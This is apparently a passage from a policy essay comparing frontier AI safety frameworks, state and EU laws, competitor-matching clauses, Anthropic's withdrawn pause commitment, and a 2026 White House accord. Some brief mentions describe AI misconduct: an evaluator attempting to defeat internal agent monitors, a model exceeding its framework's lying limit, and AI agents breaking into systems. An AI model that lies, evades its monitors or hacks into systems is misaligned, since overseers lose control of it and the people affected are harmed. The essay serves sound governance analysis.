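Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined, but in December 2025 METR still listed no framework from them or from Zhipu.

DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no published safety framework from the company. In the first half of 2025, METR published three evaluations that covered DeepSeek models. METR did this without the company's involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the model weights. The public learned something about the models' abilities from this testing, without DeepSeek adopting any safety practice.

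The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute that never joined the Seoul commitments, is a better example of adoption by an outsider. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, which makes it much closer to the Seoul design than the industry commitments of seven months earlier were. If its authors drew on the Western frameworks, this is spillover that an audit of the signatories would miss, though it involves one laboratory and not the large companies that run China's most popular models.

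### From company policy to law

Legislators can spread a practice much faster than companies can by imitating one another. They have taken up the frameworks in three main places.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Penalty for breaking one's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework covering thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and comply with it | Up to $1 million per violation |
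| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same duties | Up to $1 million at first, and up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, although the AI Act itself binds others too | Set measurable risk levels, test thoroughly, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Indirect: the European Commission can fine companies for breaking the act |

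Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. Before releasing a model, or using it extensively inside the company, it must review whether the safeguards are adequate. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Companies had been making voluntary promises to do most of this since 2023.

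METR matched each common element of the company frameworks with relevant legal texts, and found a provision on halting development in the EU's code but none in California's SB 53. The closest SB 53 comes to a rule on halting deployment is the duty to review safeguards before a release. California can therefore punish a developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one and following it. A developer can also legally weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

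SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that falls short of an ambitious framework now risks fines as well as embarrassment. Anthropic chose to satisfy the law with a separate and reportedly thinner document, which is an early sign that developers may respond by promising less.

New York's law largely repeats California's approach, and Singer and a colleague describe it as bringing the two states into line. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it can't be the reason companies published frameworks before then, unless they were preparing for it.

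The European code is more demanding. Companies that sign it agree to develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached. As in the voluntary frameworks, companies set these levels themselves. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

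Anthropic and outside observers agree that the company frameworks influenced these measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. The similarity between the documents supports this view. SB 53 even gives the document it requires a similar name, "frontier AI framework".

However, lawmakers were discussing responsible scaling before companies showed them the idea. METR's September 2023 proposal cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Britain's technology secretary, both of which discussed it. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office, so it may have brought the idea into European rules as well as company policies. The companies probably contributed mainly by showing that the idea was practical, which helps because legislators can more easily require something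 that twelve companies already claim to do.

The frameworks might also have led to weaker laws, if legislators settled for enforcing what companies had written when they could have set their own standard. California's history counts somewhat against this. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The weaker SB 53 followed a year later, after supporters had learned how much the governor would accept, so the stricter bill probably could not have become law.

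Now that SB 53 is in force, the number of published frameworks is a much weaker measure of imitation. A large developer that publishes its first framework today may just be obeying the law, as companies outside Responsible Care did when governments required many of its practices. If the voluntary frameworks helped bring about the law, they are also partly responsible for its effects on non-signatories, but the evidence for this would have to come from the history of the legislation.

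### Permission to match a careless rival

Weaker terms can spread too, and the most important example is the clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if competitors are less careful. METR suggested such an exception at the outset because it worried that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A developer could continue despite the danger if it thought the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every alternative, including pressing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

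Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's first policy had a very narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer approaching global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to press the US government to act in that case.

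OpenAI included a comparable exception in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Other companies include comparisons with competitors in their ordinary rules, without an explicit escape clause. According to excerpts that METR collected, Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every developer protects its models badly, Google DeepMind could meet that test by doing the same. Meta sets its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model might fall below that threshold if a competitor had already released one as dangerous.

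There is a serious argument for letting a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases an equally capable model without any. If a dangerous model is already available everywhere, one company gains little for public safety by withholding another like it, and it may lose the money and influence that support its safety research. But these clauses also make developers' commitments depend on one another. Suppose five developers have promised strong safeguards with such a clause, and a sixth, which has promised nothing, releases an equally capable model without safeguards. All five can then drop their safeguards, and an auditor would find that each had complied with its framework. If the clauses applied only in an extreme emergency, the same release would probably not let any of them do this.

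It is unclear how far these terms spread by imitation. Anthropic published its second version in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause, so OpenAI could have copied it. But both companies could have taken the idea from METR's proposal, and both feared falling behind. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026 can't have caused OpenAI's clause, which was ten months older.

The removal could still influence other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund point out. They worry that these companies will now weaken their own commitments without adding the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced alongside the change. They also note that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if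 competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer took the new approach, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

Under another clause in the new policy, however, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy this clause. A company that did so would have to respond to improvements anywhere in the industry, including at a developer that had never signed any commitment. Because of the cost limit, the clause would spread cheap safeguards much more readily than expensive ones.

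### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The quickest case of imitation so far came in September 2026. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

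Altman named the source of OpenAI's promise, so tracing it doesn't require comparing definitions or interviewing employees. So far, only the promise has spread. An embedded evaluator could see a model while the company is training it and using it internally, whereas OpenAI's earlier outside tests sometimes came too late to prevent harm. Whether an evaluator sees the model at these stages depends on the access the company grants.

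Neither announcement shows that evaluators have started work, and ordinary cooperation with outsiders should not count as proof. METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with the company, ten days after Amodei's essay, but it had been testing models with both companies since March 2023. Earlier in 2026 it had also tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's cooperation. An observer could credit the new pledges with an effect only if evaluators had greater access than this, such as being able to work at the company continuously, examine unreleased models without asking each time, and publish their findings without the company's permission.

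## Which standard to use for frontier safety commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. In September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then promised to do the same. People who agree on these facts can still judge Anthropic very differently. Some ask whether a developer keeps its word, some ask whether its policy makes AI safer, and others worry about what rivals will conclude from its behavior.

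### Promises that people relied on

The argument for putting compliance first has four premises:

1. A developer that publishes a safety commitment invites employees, governments and the public to act on it.
2. Some of them do, for instance by taking a job at the company or by not pressing for a stricter law.
3. They need the commitment most when keeping it would cost the developer a great deal.
4. A commitment that the developer can drop at that point gives them no assurance.

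If these premises are true, a developer that drops a commitment has let down the people who relied on it, even if its policy did good elsewhere.

The best evidence that people relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause comes from the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in which Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, defends it in his own name. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that the policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

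Habryka is relying on his memory of conversations, many of them private, but the other side largely confirms the impression he describes. Karnofsky writes that people could easily conclude that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct it. The evidence that governments relied on the commitment is much weaker. Critics say such promises reduced the pressure on legislators, but a legislator can have many reasons for holding back a bill.

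Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed the company to revise it. Karnofsky notes that it included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A careful reader therefore had no right to count on a pause. Habryka replies that people who predicted Anthropic would use this freedom were often dismissed and insulted. It is unfair for a company to silence critics by citing the strength of a promise and later use the fine print to escape it.

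That reply is convincing to the extent that Anthropic's staff encouraged the stronger reading. But it requires an auditor to judge Anthropic by what people reasonably understood instead of by the text. The text was not breached, because Anthropic changed the rule before it applied. An auditor may still find a serious breach of what people understood, but will have to rely on recollections and forum comments to establish it.

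Defenders also say that the old rule was a bad one, so keeping it would have done harm. Many critics can accept this. Habryka thinks Anthropic could never have protected its models from state-backed hackers, so it would eventually have had to change the commitment or ruin itself. He blames the company for making the commitment and for dismissing the people who said it was unachievable. An engineer who discovers that a bridge will collapse if he builds it as agreed should not build it that way, but he is still accountable to the customer. Similarly, when an AI developer breaks a commitment, its next promise counts for less. A developer that wants to stay free to change its mind could say that it "intends" to do something and use "commits" only for promises it will keep even when doing so hurts it.

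Announcing the change early reduces the harm. Employees who joined because of the promised pause can leave, and legislators who trusted the promise can reconsider whether to legislate, before the company builds a model that would have triggered the pause.

### Judging a policy by its results

Karnofsky thinks the critics misunderstand what these policies were for. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and says it had three goals: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

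In his view, none of the three depends on ironclad commitments. A company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety, even if it could legally rewrite the standard. Legislators can copy a practice many companies follow, even if those companies haven't committed to it permanently. Published test results inform people with or without such a commitment.

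Karnofsky then argues that rigid commitments can do harm, because nobody knows years in advance which safeguards will matter most. Anthropic's policy required stronger security once its models reached a certain level. The company put much of its effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes a large file slow to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He concludes that people should judge any revision by whether it is an improvement, without presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign.

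Karnofsky's best evidence that a revisable policy can change conduct is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. To stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, the company had to run classifiers inside its products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get other companies that offer its models to apply the same rules. These tasks fell to departments with other priorities. He believes they got done only because the policy had made resistance to jailbreaks a declared company goal. A public report on the safeguards also helped, because employees who wanted to weaken one knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

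This is an insider's account, but it describes a plausible mechanism in detail. It is better evidence that the policy changed what employees did than that it made anyone safer. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Habryka believes that someone can jailbreak any current model in roughly ten hours, which would barely delay a person serious about building a weapon. He admits he has spent only about five hours on the question.

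There is a tension in Karnofsky's argument. Embarrassment drives companies to meet their targets only if people treat a retreat as embarrassing. If observers stop presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign, a company that is about to miss a target can revise it and avoid much of the embarrassment. His second goal has a similar problem. He says it is much easier for regulators to require what developers already do, so a developer that gives up a practice makes it harder to require. (The pause was only ever a promise, so this point applies more to safeguards that companies have actually built.)

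Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He would like somewhat less friction, but still some. In the new policy, Anthropic also says it will strive not to weaken its goals simply because it can't carry them out. Karnofsky expects that missing a goal would annoy the company's leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He compares the new goals to a runner's personal record, which motivates the runner more than the world record because the runner might beat it. He concedes that it is an open question whether goals without the threat of a pause will be as powerful. Observers can check this over the next year by counting the goals Anthropic meets, misses and weakens, and noting the reasons it gives.

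A harder question is who decides whether a revision is an improvement. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress, and chooses what to redact from its risk reports. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on time, but mostly only the company has the information needed to judge whether it chose the right security project. Judging by results therefore gives the company more influence over the verdict. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare different companies' reports, which would help. But according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer in March 2026 explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic, so there was little to compare.

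### What rivals may copy

Keeping a promise and influencing others may be harder to separate than the two positions so far assume. Developers can't see most of what happens inside a rival, so they respond to what is visible, and a broken or withdrawn promise is visible. If each developer's willingness to accept a burden depends on how many others seem to accept it, one retreat can lead to more, just as the last adopter in Granovetter's model gives up when the first one does. On this view, compliance matters partly because it affects later diffusion.

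Williams and Freund's worry that rivals will follow Anthropic's retreat fits this view. If the developer best known for caution says its commitments were unrealistic, a rival can cite that statement to excuse loosening its own commitments, particularly those on pausing deployment.

Karnofsky replies that there was little to lose. He doesn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A company that made the promise to look good would abandon it as soon as it became hard to keep. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until a dangerous model forced a decision, rivals would have learned a worse lesson, that a company can drop a commitment the moment it becomes inconvenient.

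Williams and Freund partly agree. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the commitment but invoked the exception for when competitors are careless, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little to the existing danger even if it added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option, and say they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they also think a pause could have been a credible warning that pushed others to act, and that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report while justifying the release would not have the same force.

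Even when a developer is honest about weakening a commitment, a rival may weaken its own without being honest about it. There is little evidence on whether this has happened. OpenAI's earlier clause about careless competitors shows that developers were already loosening their commitments for their own reasons. OpenAI's September promise about evaluators shows that new promises can still spread after a retreat, though promises are easy to make.

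A better test would compare each rival's framework as it stood on 23 February 2026, the day before the revision, with its later versions. If several rivals weakened their conditions for halting, cited Anthropic and added no new reporting, the worry would look justified. If their drafts had started changing earlier, competition between them would be a better explanation. Either way, the argument from imitation can't establish which promises should survive. If a rule diverts effort from more useful safeguards, it is good for other companies to drop it too.

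### What happens when somebody keeps score

Developers read the indexes that grade them, as do employees, customers and journalists. A measure that describes conduct fairly well can therefore start to change that conduct.

Suppose company A promises ten demanding tests and runs eight, company B promises two easy ones and runs both, and company C promises nothing. A's compliance rate is 80% and B's is 100%. C has no rate, so it never appears on a list of companies that broke their promises. A can raise its rate to 100% by deleting the two promises it failed to keep, without running any more tests. It could also rewrite them so vaguely that no auditor could show a breach.

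Fines for breaking one's own framework add to this incentive. California, for example, can charge up to $1 million per violation. If A expects a 10% chance of breaking each of its ten promises, it should expect one violation on average, and up to $1 million in fines. With two promises, the expected fine falls to at most $200,000. Both sums are small for the large developers the law covers, so the fines alone are a weak reason to promise less. The lawsuits and bad publicity that could follow an official finding of a violation are probably a stronger reason.

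Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic to conclude that a model hadn't passed a threshold, and scoring compliance can also add to that pressure. He says that people who think a rule is unreasonable tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

An evaluator can limit these problems. Its index could show the difficulty of each company's promises beside its compliance rate. It could also list withdrawn promises next to broken ones, with dates, and include companies like C with a blank compliance rate, so that readers notice which companies never promised anything.

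Scoring diffusion creates a different problem, because a company's claim of influence is hard to disprove. Imitation may take years, happen in another country, or produce something only roughly similar. When a company says that its policy helped inform a law, it is rarely clear what evidence would count against the claim. A more useful claim would name the outsiders, the practice and the date in advance, so that anyone could check it. For example, a sponsor could predict that at least three of five named companies will have hired an external auditor by the end of 2027.

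A company can also use credit for its influence to excuse dropping a commitment. Anthropic presented its record of influence in the same announcement that ended its commitment to pause. Even if every claim in that record is right, a transparency law in New York does nothing for an employee who joined because of that commitment.

It can also be hard to decide who deserves the credit. Suppose four developers adopt a practice after a rival's example, an adviser's proposal and a government deadline, any one of which would have persuaded all four. If the rival, the adviser and the government each claim all four adoptions, they claim twelve in total. Removing any one of the three influences would have changed nothing, because the other two would have sufficed, but without any of them, none of the developers would have adopted the practice. In such cases it makes sense to report a combined effect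 of four and say that it can't be divided among the three.

Finally, counting adopters favours commitments that are easy to adopt. A sponsor that wants a high score would do best to promote a short document with a respectable title, because far more companies will adopt that than will agree to stop training a model. Counting only companies that have followed the practice at some sacrifice would give sponsors a better incentive, but it would take much more work.

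### Choosing by the decision at hand

Someone who wants to hold a signatory to account should use compliance. The evidence is the text in force at the time, any public statements that gave it a stronger meaning, and what the company did. When xAI released a model that exceeded the limit for lying in its own framework, showing that other companies had copied the framework would not have been a defence. A commitment's good effects might reasonably make a critic more lenient about the consequences of breaking it, but they don't change whether the company kept it.

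A sponsor deciding whether to seek another pledge should care more about effects, on outsiders as well as signatories, than about compliance. The compliance record is still useful for showing which clauses companies keep. The Seoul deadline led several companies to publish a framework, but some of the frameworks leave out conditions for halting. This suggests asking for steps that have a deadline and that anyone can check. A sponsor who looked only at the signatories that failed to publish might have given up on pledges, even though this one had just led several other companies to publish.

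Legislators need to know whether a safety practice reduces the danger and which developers won't adopt it voluntarily. Neither compliance nor diffusion measures whether it reduces the danger. If a practice works and most developers follow it, a law would require little change from them and would bind the few who don't, which matters a great deal if one careless developer can cause the harm. If a practice works but companies drop it when it becomes expensive, their poor compliance is an argument for a law.

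Legislators may hesitate in the second case because they will have little proof that the practice is feasible. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. This concern is sensible up to a point, but it gives developers some control over the evidence. If none of them tries an expensive safeguard, they can all say that nobody has shown it is practical. A government could pay for a trial, or require the safeguard first at a few companies, instead of waiting for a volunteer.

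### The White House accord

The most recent test of all this is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of oversight at each company:

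- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

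The signatories also say they will meet regularly to set standards, and that "over time" it may make sense to put these steps into law.

In the accord, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States writes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a contract, because nobody can show that a company has broken them. This is slightly unfair, since the accord ends with the statement that each company is "committed to doing this", but it is unclear what that promise requires. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky notes that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure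 them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

An outside audit would be more informative if all six companies faced the same one. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The companies also face no penalties and don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

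The accord has become easier to check since then. In October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton said after its first meeting that it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for setting up the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

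Evaluators can use these dates to check compliance, but mostly that means checking whether teams, auditors and committees exist. To learn whether the accord changed anything, they also have to find out what each company was doing on 28 September. They should preferably do this before the first deadline, while people still remember and the companies have less reason to present old arrangements as new.

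| Layer and date | Baseline to record now | Compliance record | Data on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls, 31 January | Controls already running, and since when | The written standards, and cases where a model got into a system it shouldn't have | Whether they run similar controls, and when they decided to |
| Internal team, 31 December | Existing safety staff and their powers | New posts, and whether the team can delay a release | When they created or expanded such teams |
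| External auditor, 31 December | Earlier outside reviews and contracts | The auditor's name, access, fees and freedom to publish | Whether they hire auditors, and on whose terms |
| Board committee, 31 January | Committees that already existed | Meeting dates, members' ties to the company, problems fixed | Committees they had before or have set up since |

The baseline is unlikely to be zero. Under its February policy, Anthropic already had a third party check every year whether it was following its main procedural commitments, as Williams and Freund describe. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, and more than two weeks before the accord, both companies had promised to admit embedded evaluators. If all six signatories have an external auditor on 1 January but two of them already had one in August, compliance will be 100%, but the accord will have led at most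 four of them to appoint one.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists outsiders to start with. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the most useful comparisons, because both develop advanced models and published frameworks after Seoul. AMD is more like Nvidia, since both sell chips. The accord has affected all of these companies to some degree, so an evaluator should also follow developers further from it, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. The accord refers to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) notes that deployers are far more numerous. It is unclear whether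 any deployers will adopt the four layers.

If outsiders start hiring auditors, the accord will be only one possible reason. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois now requires safety audits, that California is creating a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with much the same principles. The break-ins by AI agents over the summer, which alarmed everyone at once, could also be a reason. If an outsider copied a standard from the signatories' meetings, that would be clearer evidence of the accord's influence. Those meetings may run into trouble, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

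The December and January dates are enough to start holding the six companies to account, and journalists can ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor may publish. A sponsor considering a similar pledge elsewhere would do better to wait for the data on outsiders. Legislators may not have that long. The task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. If the count began when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. By then the task force will probably know whether the auditors and committees exist, but it will have seen very little of their work, so it should not treat perfect compliance as a reason to advise against a law.
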